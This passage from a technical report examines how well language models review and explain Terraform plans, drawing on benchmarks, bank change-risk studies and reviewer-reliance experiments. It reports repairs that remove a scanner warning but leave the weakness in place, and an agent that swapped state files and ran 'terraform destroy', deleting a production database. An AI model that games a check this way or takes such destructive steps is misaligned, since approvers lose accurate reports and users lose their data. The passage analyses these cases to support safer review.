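The study also can't show that models find what fixed rules miss, because its labels came from three rule-based scanners. Ghorab and Saied counted a file as faulty if at least one scanner flagged it, so a perfect score would only mean that the model matched the scanners. But the scanners do miss problems. In a separate set of 2,097 files, the three scanners together found 1,686 distinct problems, and the best single scanner found only 1,082.

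### Current AI code reviewers

The strongest results with recent models come from ordinary program code. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects that had each introduced a known bug. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and users or developers found the others later. The researchers gave an AI agent the project as it stood at the time, the proposed change and its description, without telling it that there was a bug. The agent wrote a ranked list of comments, and three other models judged whether any comment identified the known bug.

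Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. The best result in February 2026 was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 5 reached its score by July, so figures for older models, including those in the Ansible and Kubernetes studies, probably understate what a current model can do.

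Some of the findings carry over to Terraform fairly well:

- Agents did worse on large changes, and on changes that mixed several kinds of file.
- The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it took other knowledge of the project.
- On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, results were up to 25.5% lower.
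- Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on refactorings, which is how the orders pull request presents itself.

An agent that gets the plan should therefore have a better chance with the orders change than one that gets only the edited files. Yang and colleagues didn't test plans, though, and they warn that results may differ for projects that are mostly configuration.

### False alarms

The benchmark measures how many known bugs an agent finds, not how many of its other comments are wrong. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and each task had one known bug. Some of the other comments may have been useful and others mistaken.

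Firouzi and colleagues did include files without faults, though 341 of their 430 files were faulty. Their results with the simple prompt imply that roughly nine in ten of the models' warnings were correct, but a program that flagged every file would have been right 79% of the time. Harmful plans are much rarer in most teams, so most of the same models' warnings there would be false alarms.

Suppose that a team gets 1,000 plans and 10 of them are harmful. A model catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. The number of alarms is

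> 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 9 + 99 = 108.

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or one in twelve, are for harmful plans. Checking all of them takes the team 18 hours at ten minutes each.

Catching every harmful plan would barely increase the share of alarms that are real, since only 10 of 109 would be. Reducing the share of harmless plans wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% helps far more, because 9 of about 19 alarms would then be real. Comparing two models therefore requires results on harmless plans as well as harmful ones.

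The flags are useful even though only one flagged plan in twelve is harmful, because a team picking plans at random would have to read 100 on average to find a harmful one. Of the 892 plans that the model doesn't flag, only one is harmful. An approver who reads every plan anyway loses nothing by starting with the flagged ones. However, a team that automatically applies the unflagged plans will also apply the harmful one among them.

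### Repairs that only satisfy the scanner

When a pull request claims to fix a security warning, the approver has to judge whether the weakness is really gone. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) studied such changes by testing how well models repair Terraform files. It did not test how well they explain them, but an explanation should reveal the failures the paper describes.

Alsaid and colleagues had three models each repair 96 Terraform modules, for 288 repairs in total. Of these modules, 28 contained a planted fault and 68 were real modules from public GitHub projects. For each repair, the model got a complete Terraform file, one warning from the security scanner Checkov, and instructions to make a minimal fix and leave unrelated resources alone. The researchers ran five checks on each result. Where they could compare the plans from before and after the repair, people judged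 whether the weakness was gone.

| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The targeted warning has disappeared | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| A full scan gives no warnings at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Terraform accepts the file as valid | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| The plan can be compared with the earlier one | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
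| "Deceptive fixes" among the real modules that people judged | 10 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

In this study, a deceptive fix removes the warning but leaves the weakness in place. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive, and Alsaid and colleagues found no evidence that it did. The rates in the last row, from 57.1% to 71.4%, are the study's main result.

Two of the low figures partly reflect how the test was set up. The prompt told the models to fix only one warning, so a file that started with five would still have four after a correct repair and would fail the full scan. Many of the real modules couldn't produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment lacked things they depended on.

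One of the permissions cases shows what a deceptive fix looks like. An AWS permission policy consists of statements, each of which allows certain actions on certain resources, and `*` stands for all of them. The original policy allowed every action on every resource in S3, Amazon's file storage. The model split the statement in two, roughly like this (the names are invented):

```
Before:
  Allow  s3:*           on  *

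After:
  Allow  s3:GetObject   on  arn:aws:s3:::app-logs/*
  Allow  s3:*           on  *
```

AWS combines the permissions that the statements allow, so the narrow new statement doesn't restrict the broad one, and access stays the same. An explanation that read "adds a statement limited to the log files" would be true but would lead an approver to think access had been narrowed.

### How far to trust the deceptive-fix rate

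The rate is based on 14 real-world cases per model. For Gemini, the main model in the study, the 95% confidence interval is 45.4% to 88.3%. All three models are out of date.

The 14 cases are not typical of the real modules either. When Alsaid and colleagues added what was missing from the test environment, 45 of Gemini's 68 real-world repairs reached the comparison instead of 14. Under these conditions, they report 28 proper fixes, 3 repairs that left the warning in place, and no deceptive repairs. If these 31 repairs are the additional cases, as the totals suggest, then 10 of 45 repairs were deceptive (22% rather than 71%).

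The permissions cases have a more basic problem. Nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes concern a single Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a rule against `*` in a permission policy's resources. In Checkov's own list, CKV2_AWS_11 is a rule about logging network traffic, and the rules against `*` are CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes a rule with a matching number that also concerns traffic logs.

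The study may give the wrong number. But if the number is right, the models had a warning about logging to fix, and they followed the prompt by leaving the permissions alone. The original outputs, which Alsaid and colleagues say they have released, should show whether the number is right.

Other details are inconsistent. The study describes the nine repairs as passing all five checks, but nine of the ten deceptive fixes triggered a new warning, so most of them can't have passed the full scan. The study also counts another case as deceptive although the model cut the policy from every action in IAM, AWS's permission system, to read-only ones. That cut is a real improvement, even though the `*` remained.

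Alsaid and colleagues cite earlier work by Low and colleagues in which 20.4% of a GPT-4 system's apparent successes either failed Terraform's validation or didn't address the actual fault. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) recommend limiting repeated repairs to a stopping point with a pass rate of 83.1%, because further repairs risk damaging security elsewhere.

People in the study recognized the surviving `*` by looking for it in the plan JSON, a method approvers can use too. Alsaid and colleagues also give a short script that counts the policy statements that still apply to every resource. A model explaining the plan would have the same information, but nobody has tested whether it would detect the `*`.

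### Judging intent

There is less evidence on how well models identify the intent behind a change. Barrak and colleagues also had GPT-6 Luna mark whether each change broadened permissions and whether its purpose was to reduce a security risk. The permissions label met their standard for drawing conclusions, which was at least 70% precision and recall on ten or more examples, but the security purpose label did not. This is consistent with the idea that models can identify what a change does more reliably than why somebody made it, though it is only one comparison.

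The same study had the model say why people had closed pull requests without merging them, and it was right in 92% of the held-out cases. But a later audit found that GPT-6 Luna and a second model that checked its work had applied the label "unclear" to most of the pull requests that nobody meant to merge, even when the two models agreed. The model was therefore weak on the cases where intent was the issue, despite its high overall accuracy, and adding a second model didn't expose this weakness.

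Wrongly calling the reason for a firewall change unclear is a safer mistake than inventing a reason, because an approver who reads "unclear" can ask the author. Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes trusted misleading descriptions or code comments, the same mistake as in the misleading explanation of the orders plan.

### Predicting harm

No published study seems to test whether a model can predict the harm from a Terraform plan. The nearest evidence is about agents that carry out infrastructure work themselves. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as restoring a crashed service, with three attempts at each. It checked whether the system worked, whether the repair lasted (for example, through a restart), and whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

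The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. Not every task had all three kinds of check, so the figures don't all cover the same repairs. Still, they suggest that agents focus more on the immediate result than on its later consequences.

Repairing a running system is very different from reading a plan. An agent may know that a repair won't survive a restart but run out of time to fix it, so a model that only has to list the risks may do better. But Gao and colleagues let their agents inspect the running system, while a model that gets only a plan would have to predict the harm without seeing what depends on the database.

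### A test for plan explanations

A proper test could use the planted faults suggested earlier for testing AI reviewers, starting with real plans that teams have already applied without trouble. For each fault, someone would edit the configuration and run `terraform plan` again, so that Terraform itself produces the dangerous plan. Faults could include a rename without a `moved` block, a firewall rule open to the internet, a database that loses its final backup, and a permission policy that still contains `*` after a supposed fix. The test would also include the unchanged plans to measure false alarms.

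A test that used only planted faults would make the models look better than they are. Ghorab and Saied's models did far better on data with injected faults than on whole files, and in the TerraProbe study, Gemini properly fixed all 23 planted faults that people judged. The test should also include plans that caused real incidents, much as Yang and colleagues took their bugs from project histories. The plan behind DoorDash's 2021 accident would be a good candidate.

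Before any model runs, two engineers write down what a good explanation of each plan must mention, with the resource address and how serious it is. Other people then score each explanation for omissions, inventions and severity. The two sample explanations of the orders plan, from the case for asking a model, would score like this:

| What the scorer looks for | The explanation with addresses | The smooth explanation |
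| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission: the database deletion | Reported | Omitted, because it describes a rename |
| Omission: the open firewall rule | Reported | Omitted, because it mentions only an updated rule |
| Invention: claims that the plan doesn't support | None, and it marks its guess about the rename as "probably" | The rule changes "to match" the new name |
| Severity | Both dangers come first | "The overall risk is low" |

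Omissions need to be weighted by importance, or a model could score well by describing 40 tag corrections perfectly while missing the deletion. A simple scheme could give the deletion 10 points, the firewall rule 10 and all the tag corrections together 1. The smooth explanation would then get 1 point out of 21. The order of the findings also matters, because an approver may stop after the first paragraph. In the code-review benchmark, Opus 5's first comment identified the known bug in 48.3% of the cases that reviewers had caught before the merge, compared with 79.6% for its first five comments.

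The scorers can test how well a model judges intent by pairing the same plan with different descriptions. If a plan deletes the old orders database, the deletion is probably intended when the description is "retire the old orders database" and probably a mistake when it is "tidy module names". A model that interprets the deletion the same way in both cases isn't using the description, and one that calls it a rename in the second case is relying on the description too much. To test predictions of harm, a team can apply some of the plans to a copy of its systems and compare what breaks with what the model predicted.

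The test needs many plans. If a model catches 90 of 100 planted faults, its true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. To show that the model wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless plans, the team would have to test about 300 of them without a false alarm. The team should run each plan several times, since a model's answers vary. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the input. A model that does well on plan JSON may do worse on the printed plan, which contains less information.

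## What a Terraform plan does not show

Plan JSON contains more than the printed plan, but both leave out facts that an approver needs, so a model could explain a plan perfectly and still mislead its reader. Suppose the online shop's approver gets a flawless explanation of the orders plan. The approver has the author fix the firewall rule, and accepts the new, empty database because the team has a backup to restore into it. But the finance team's nightly reporting job, which is in another Terraform workspace, connects to the old database's address. The plan has no entry for that job, so the explanation leaves it out, and there is no sales report the next morning.

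A Terraform plan shows nothing outside the configuration, the state and the real objects that the state lists, and it omits some of what is inside them.

### Values that do not exist yet

A plan can mark a value "(known after apply)" even when the safety of the change depends on it. Suppose a plan creates a network and a firewall rule, and the rule takes its allowed addresses from a lookup that depends on the new network. HashiCorp's *References to Named Values* explains that Terraform postpones such a lookup until the apply. The reviewer then sees "(known after apply)" and can't tell from the plan whether the rule will allow `10.0.0.0/16` or `0.0.0.0/0`. Any value that Terraform computes from an unknown one is unknown too. A model that also gets the configuration can trace where the value will come from, but can't determine what it will be.

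Terraform may also fail to notice that a value is unsuitable until the apply, which then fails partway through.

### The reporting job in another workspace

How much the approver can learn about the reporting job from the plan depends on how the job gets the database's address. HashiCorp's *Remote State* describes how one team can publish details such as network IDs through its state for other teams' configurations to use. If the shop publishes the address this way, the plan will show the change under "Changes to Outputs", which suggests that something elsewhere may use the address but doesn't identify what. HashiCorp's *The terraform_remote_state Data Source* recommends writing shared values to a separate store where possible. The plan would then include an entry for the stored address, but it still wouldn't list the jobs that read it. If somebody in finance typed the address into the job's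 settings, the plan will contain no hint that the job uses it.

HCP Terraform can list dependent workspaces if someone has declared them. According to HashiCorp's *Run triggers*, an administrator can set a workspace to start a run after a successful apply in any of up to 20 other workspaces. The plan details then list the workspaces where runs will start. An approver who saw finance's workspace there could ask what it does. But its run would start only after Terraform had deleted the old database, and by default somebody would have to approve that run too.

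A failed report may be better than a wrong one. If the new database happens to get the old address, the job will connect without an error and report zero sales.

### Scripts and actions

HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* advises trying every alternative before using provisioners, the scripts that run when Terraform creates or destroys a resource. One reason is that Terraform "cannot predictably model" what they do. The printed plan may show a new server, for example, but not that a script will then log in to it and join it to a production cluster.

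A script that doesn't run can matter just as much. Suppose the shop's database module contains a script meant to export all orders before Terraform destroys the database. Terraform runs such a script only if the configuration still contains it for that resource, and after the rename, nothing in the configuration has the old address. Terraform would delete the database without exporting the orders, though a reviewer who finds the script in the module's folder may conclude that the deletion is safe.

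Actions, which were added in Terraform 1.14, are easier to spot because they do appear in the plan. Schmidt (2025), an engineer on the Terraform team, shows them grouped under the resource that triggers them. In HashiCorp's *Invoke actions with Terraform*, a sample plan to run a function on AWS ends with "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy. Actions: 1 to invoke."

That plan shows the function's name and the message Terraform will send it, but not what the function does with the message. In the tutorial, the function only puts a message in a queue, but a function with an equally harmless-looking plan entry could delete every order older than a year. The tutorial's confirmation prompt includes the words "without modifying real infrastructure", which a model could easily repeat in its explanation.

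### Changes outside Terraform

A plan shows the infrastructure as it was when Terraform last read it. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* explains that HCP Terraform discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms it, but a change made by hand in AWS's web console doesn't alter the state. Suppose a plan saved on Monday deletes an unused database, and on Tuesday a colleague loads customer records into it. HCP Terraform will still apply the plan on Wednesday. Even a new plan wouldn't show the records, because it lists a database's settings and not its contents.

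Some plans are already out of date when Terraform creates them. HashiCorp notes that reading each real object can take hundreds of milliseconds, so many large users run Terraform with `-refresh=false`. Terraform then relies on the values stored in its state, and HashiCorp warns that this can make the plan incomplete or wrong.

A configuration's author can also use the `ignore_changes` setting to list attributes that Terraform should ignore when planning updates, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. If a firewall rule's address range were on that list and someone widened it by hand, no later plan would propose narrowing it again.

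### A missing state file or the wrong account

Terraform doesn't search AWS for a similar resource before creating one that its state doesn't list. Without its state file, the shop's configuration would produce a plan to create a second database and a second network, with nothing to change or destroy. That plan would pass a rule against deletions, and a model could correctly report that it deletes nothing. By default, Terraform keeps the state in the directory where it runs, so the shop could lose it just by switching to a new laptop.

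An engineer who logs in to the production account instead of the test account may get a plan similar to the one for the test account. The full identifier of an AWS resource often includes the account number, but in HashiCorp's tutorial on actions, the identifier of a new role is "(known after apply)" and appears in full only when Terraform is about to destroy the role. The AWS provider's `allowed_account_ids` setting makes Terraform stop if the account isn't on a list.

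### Intent and timing

A plan doesn't show whether somebody intended a change or whether this is a good time for it. For example, Terraform prints the same plan to cut an online shop's web servers from six to two whether a holiday sale ended last week or starts next week. The cut is a sensible saving in the first case but could cause an outage in the second.

### The DataTalks.Club loss

The small setup mistake in Alexey Grigorev's accident was a missing state file. The accident destroyed DataTalks.Club's production systems in February 2026, including a course platform with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev published a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

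Grigorev was moving another website to AWS with Claude Code. The agent advised keeping the site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev added it to the platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month. On the evening of February 26:

1. At about 10 p.m., Claude Code ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform began creating everything again.
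2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and asked about it. The agent replied that, as far as Terraform knew, nothing existed yet. Grigorev canceled the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
3. Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev didn't notice.
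5. The agent said it couldn't continue the cleanup as before and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it.
6. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers.

The agent reasoned that Terraform should remove the resources because Terraform had created them. This sounded reasonable because it would have worked before the agent swapped the state files. `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state, and after the swap the state listed the production systems instead of the duplicates.

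The automated snapshots disappeared too. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that AWS deletes a database's automated backups in the same region unless the deletion request specifies keeping them. Manual snapshots remain. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill, and by 12:30 a.m. AWS had found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. AWS restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion, with 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone. AWS doesn't guarantee this kind of recovery, saying only that it "might be possible" for up to six days.

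This incident involved an agent running commands, not a failed plan approval. Grigorev didn't go through the first plan, and noticed that Terraform was creating resources only after the apply had begun. Grigorev then trusted the agent to identify the duplicate resources, and saw its reason for running `terraform destroy` but didn't stop it. The post-mortem describes no review of what that command would delete, and says that it ran with automatic approval. A destroy plan would have listed the production database, so someone who read it would have had a good chance of preventing the loss. Only the first plan illustrates a gap in what plans show, because it could list every new resource correctly without showing that the state file was missing.

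Afterwards, Grigorev moved the state to S3, Amazon's file storage, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command by hand. The database has deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Each night, a program restores the latest automated backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that it works.

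Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting blocks `terraform destroy` and any plan that would destroy the resource. It would probably have prevented the DataTalks.Club loss. But HashiCorp warns that the setting has no effect once someone removes the resource from the configuration. The rename in the orders plan does this, so `prevent_destroy` wouldn't stop that deletion. AWS's own deletion protection would stop both.

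### Predicting incidents from past changes

A Terraform plan also does not show how similar changes turned out. Two banks have tried to give approvers that record, but neither bank's system reads Terraform plans.

*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the risk of changes at the Royal Bank of Canada, where engineers had previously rated their own changes in a questionnaire. A machine-learning model made of decision trees calculates the score from 28 measurements, including how many applications depend on the one being changed and that application's history of incidents. The bank decided against using a language model for the scoring, partly because the same change could get a different score each time.

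One measurement comes from the text of the change request. SENTRY finds the 100 most similar earlier requests and gives each a weight:

> 0.4 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 0.6 / (60 + rank by shared words)

If the earlier change caused an incident, SENTRY multiplies the weight by points for the incident's severity. It then adds the results, so a request that resembles many past failures gets a high score.

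The data contained about 183 changes that had caused major incidents between January 2021 and June 2026, and roughly four other changes for each. In a test on 203 changes, SENTRY flagged 22 of the 35 that had caused major incidents (63%) and 18 of the other 168. The questionnaire catches about 20% of the changes that cause major incidents.

More than half of SENTRY's alarms were therefore real, but only because harmful changes made up a far larger share of the test than of a bank's normal changes. The 183 changes amount to about 33 a year. If a bank makes 100,000 changes a year and 33 cause major incidents, SENTRY would, at the same error rates, catch about 21 of the 33 and raise about 10,700 false alarms, or roughly 500 for each harmful change it caught. The real ratio may be better, because some of the other changes in the data had caused minor incidents and were probably harder to distinguish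 from those that caused major ones.

Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, ran a more realistic test at the Dutch bank ING. They used 175,000 changes from a single year, of which 2.4% had caused a high-priority incident. They trained three kinds of model on the first eight months, chose the alarm thresholds using the next two, and tested the models on the last two. The last column in the table gives the chance that a method scores a random harmful change above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

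| Method | Share of alarms that were real | Ranking score (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ING's existing rules | 4% | 0.55 |
| HGBC | 2% | 0.61 |
| XGBoost | 5% | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 2% | 0.67 |
| LightGBM with data on each team's record | 4% | 0.60 |

SENTRY had a ranking score of 0.87, but it was tested on a very different set of changes. At ING, an alarm that is correct 2% of the time is about as useful as picking changes at random.

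Kapel and colleagues prefer LightGBM with the team data, mainly because its "weighted recall" was 0.93, compared with 0.56 for the existing rules. Their formula gives overall accuracy, not the share of harmful changes that the model caught, as the name suggests. A model that never raised an alarm would score about 0.98, or roughly 0.9 with the extra weight they give to serious incidents. XGBoost looks like the better choice. Kapel and colleagues sensibly recommend using the scores to rank changes for closer review rather than treating each alarm as a final decision.

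SENTRY might help with the reporting job if the bank's records listed that job as depending on the orders database. But scoring requests by their text could make the orders change look safer than it is, because a request called "tidy module names" resembles many harmless cleanups.

### Mapping dependencies

Dependency maps can show connections between workspaces that a plan doesn't, so they are a more direct way to find the reporting job. HashiCorp announced Infragraph in September 2025 as a continuously updated graph of a company's infrastructure that people and AI agents can query. Overmind, a commercial tool, starts from a Terraform plan, looks up the affected resources in the live cloud account and follows their connections to other resources.

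A tool can find a connection to a database only if the connection is recorded somewhere the tool looks. If a reporting job runs on AWS and its settings contain the database's address, a tool that reads those settings could find the connection. If finance runs the job from an outside analytics service, the AWS settings may not mention it. The team could also check which programs have connected to the database in the past month, though that could miss a job that runs once a quarter.

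### What closes each gap

Incident prediction closes none of these gaps by itself, but it can tell approvers which changes to examine more closely. Other measures help with particular gaps:

| Gap | What helps before the apply | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown values | Applying the change in a test environment first | Production gets different values |
| Services in other workspaces | A dependency map or declared run triggers | The service is outside the map |
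| Scripts and actions | Reading their code and running them in a test environment | They affect a system that the test environment lacks |
| Changes after the plan | A fresh plan just before the apply | The database now contains important data |
| Missing state or wrong account | Shared remote state and a list of allowed accounts | Someone swaps in another state file, as at DataTalks.Club |
| Intent | Asking the author | The author doesn't understand the change either |

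Deletion protection and backups limit the damage when everyone has missed the danger, though they don't give the approver any information. If AWS's deletion protection were on, the apply would fail when Terraform tried to delete the orders database. But Terraform doesn't undo the changes it has already made, so the firewall rule might still be open to the internet. A backup restores only the data it contains, so if the shop's latest snapshot is from 2 a.m. and Terraform deletes the database at 5 p.m., the shop loses fifteen hours of orders. Someone also has to update the reporting job with the database's new address.

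## How explanations change what reviewers catch

An explanation is meant to help an approver catch the dangers in a plan, but it may also change how the approver reads the plan. It succeeds only if the approver catches more dangers with it than without it. Even a model that finds most faults can make the result worse if the approver stops looking for the rest.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies whether language models rely too much on security scanners. It also summarizes earlier research on people and describes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't mention.

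Suppose the online shop's orders pull request now includes the "moved" block, but the explanation calls it leftover code. The approver would make an error of commission by having the author remove it, and the next plan would then delete the database. A developer interviewed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes people making the same kind of error with ordinary code. They change the code to match an AI comment that sounds plausible but makes no sense, and introduce a problem.

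Omissions are harder to notice. Suppose the explanation correctly reports the database deletion but leaves out the firewall rule, which opens the shop's database port to the whole internet. The approver asks for a "moved" block, the author adds it, and the new plan deletes nothing. The approver then accepts the plan, and the firewall rule takes effect without anyone having reviewed it.

### A break-even calculation

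The numbers here are invented to illustrate the trade-off. A reviewer working alone catches 60% of faults. With an explanation, the same reviewer catches 95% of the faults that the model flags, but only 30% of those it doesn't. If the model flags a share *r* of all faults, the reviewer catches

> 0.95*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*).

The reviewer catches more than the 60% of faults they would catch without the model only when the model flags more than about 46% of faults. If the model flags 90%, the reviewer catches 88.5%, a large improvement. If it flags 20%, the reviewer catches 43% and would have done better without it.

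The same model can be on both sides of the break-even point, depending on the kind of fault. Suppose that 90 out of 100 faults are of common kinds that the model usually flags, and the other 10 are rare, serious ones that it usually misses:

| Kind of fault | Number | Share the model flags | Caught alone | Caught with an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 90 | 90% | 54 | 79.7 |
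| Rare and serious | 10 | 20% | 6 | 4.3 |
| All | 100 | 83% | 60 | 84 |

The team's overall detection rate rises from 60% to 84%, but its reviewers catch fewer of the serious faults. With these numbers, the explanation increases the total loss if a serious fault costs more than about 15 times as much as a common one. A deleted production database could easily cost more than 15 times as much as a badly chosen server size.

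The calculation assumes that a reviewer alone would catch 60% of every kind of fault, but the faults that models miss may also be hard for people. If a reviewer alone would catch only 35% of them, an explanation that lowers this to 30% does little harm. Explanations do the most harm with faults that people spot easily and models don't, such as cutting the number of servers the week before a sale that everyone in the office knows about.

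### The experiment with 29 developers

Yang and colleagues, who built the code-review benchmark, cite a controlled experiment as a reason not to trust model-written reviews too much. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version, and 48 planted faults. Twenty-nine developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In one condition they started without an existing review, in another they started from a review by GPT-4, and in the third they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote the reviews for the third condition themselves but presented them as AI output.

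| Result | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Review naming every planted fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Reviewers' confidence, average out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

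Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but no more of the planted faults. GPT-4 had identified 42% of those faults on average, so these developers found very few others themselves. They mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had already flagged.

By a rough calculation, developers caught about 22% of the faults that GPT-4 missed, even lower than the 30% in the invented example, which suggests that they may have looked less carefully on their own. They kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. If they kept its correct findings at the same rate, about 37 percentage points of their 50% catch rate came from GPT-4, and they found the other 13 points themselves, among the 58% of faults that it missed. The estimate mixes averages with medians, and the faults that GPT-4 missed may have been harder than the rest, so some of the apparent drop in catch rate may not be due to reduced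 attention.

The finding of no difference is also less certain than the two identical medians make it look. The 95% confidence interval from the study's regression is wide enough that GPT-4's review could roughly halve the odds of finding a fault or double them. If a developer working alone would find a fault half the time, their chance of finding it with the review could be anywhere from 33% to 66%.

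Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers with GPT-4's help found more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They had two outside developers rate severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the extra issues people found alone averaged 1.8, and the extra issues GPT-4 found averaged 1.6. But the two raters agreed only modestly, and most of the planted faults concerned how easy the code was to maintain, not whether it worked. GPT-4 also missed at least one clear error, a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

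When the starting review named every planted fault, developers almost always kept those findings. This supports the assumption that people catch most of the faults a model flags, but it doesn't show that they can recognize a false warning, because the review contained none.

Approving a Terraform plan differs from this task because the developers read whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, could run them, and wrote comments instead of approving or rejecting the code. GPT-4 is also long out of date. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the known bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. If it did as well in the invented example, the detection rate would be 77%, well above that of the reviewer alone. The developers' tendency to focus on what the model pointed out is more likely to carry over to plan approval than GPT-4's accuracy.

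### Time and agreement

The times in the experiment don't support the claim that AI help speeds up review. Even with a completely correct review, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. But in the earlier queueing example, reviews that take 14% longer would raise the average wait from one hour to about three and a half hours.

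Something similar happened at Beko, a home appliance manufacturer, where the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after software teams adopted a GPT-4 reviewer (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024, *Automated Code Review In Practice*). Results varied by project, and the study had no control group, so something else may have caused the increase. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, meaning that they had made the suggested change, but this figure doesn't measure how often they were right to make it.

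A more recent experiment varied how much explanation reviewers saw. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people who knew Python to accept or reject nine small code changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. Participants followed the recommendation 67% of the time when they saw it alone, 89% when it came with written review comments, and 77% when they also saw a detailed explanation attached to the relevant lines of code. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant.

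Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so following it always counted as correct. The comments improved people's decisions in this experiment because they led people to follow the recommendations more often. But without any wrong recommendations, the experiment can't show whether the comments helped people understand the code or just persuaded them. If participants had followed wrong recommendations as often as they followed the correct ones, they would have rejected 33% of the wrong ones without comments and only 11% with comments.

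Participants said they most trusted the version with line-by-line explanations, but they followed the version with comments alone more often. A team that asks its approvers whether they trust the explanations may therefore learn little about how much they rely on them. The setting was also quite different from plan approval, since participants spent under three minutes on each change on average, nothing happened if they were wrong, and only about half of them worked as developers. A flaw in the randomization also made some changes appear more often in some conditions than in others.

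*Trusting the Tool* describes a pattern in earlier research that may show when explanations help. Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. An approver can quickly check a claim about a specific resource address, but not a claim that nothing else in the plan is dangerous. A good explanation should therefore protect approvers better from acting on the model's false claims (errors of commission) than from missing dangers it leaves out (errors of omission).

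### What reviewers say about their own reviews

Surveys of practitioners record opinions rather than effects, but they show what reviewers notice. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who described how they used AI for review, 79% used it to understand pull requests, the use closest to explaining a plan. Most thought AI had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who thought it had made them worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who thought it had made them slower).

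The opinion that AI makes review faster conflicts with the timings in the experiment. Better models since 2024 could explain the difference, or reviewing with AI may feel faster than it is. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This could be because busy reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, as the interviews suggest.

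When asked about relying on AI, 46% of the developers said they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. Slightly more, 54%, said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Developers offered useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for over-reliance.

Of the reviewers, 71% said that their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That shift suits Terraform less well than ordinary code, where tests catch many small errors, because the most important fact in a Terraform plan can be a detail like `skip_final_snapshot = true`. While 47% said that insufficiently thorough reviews had become more common since AI began writing code, 19% said they had become less common, and 56% felt more drained by reviewing.

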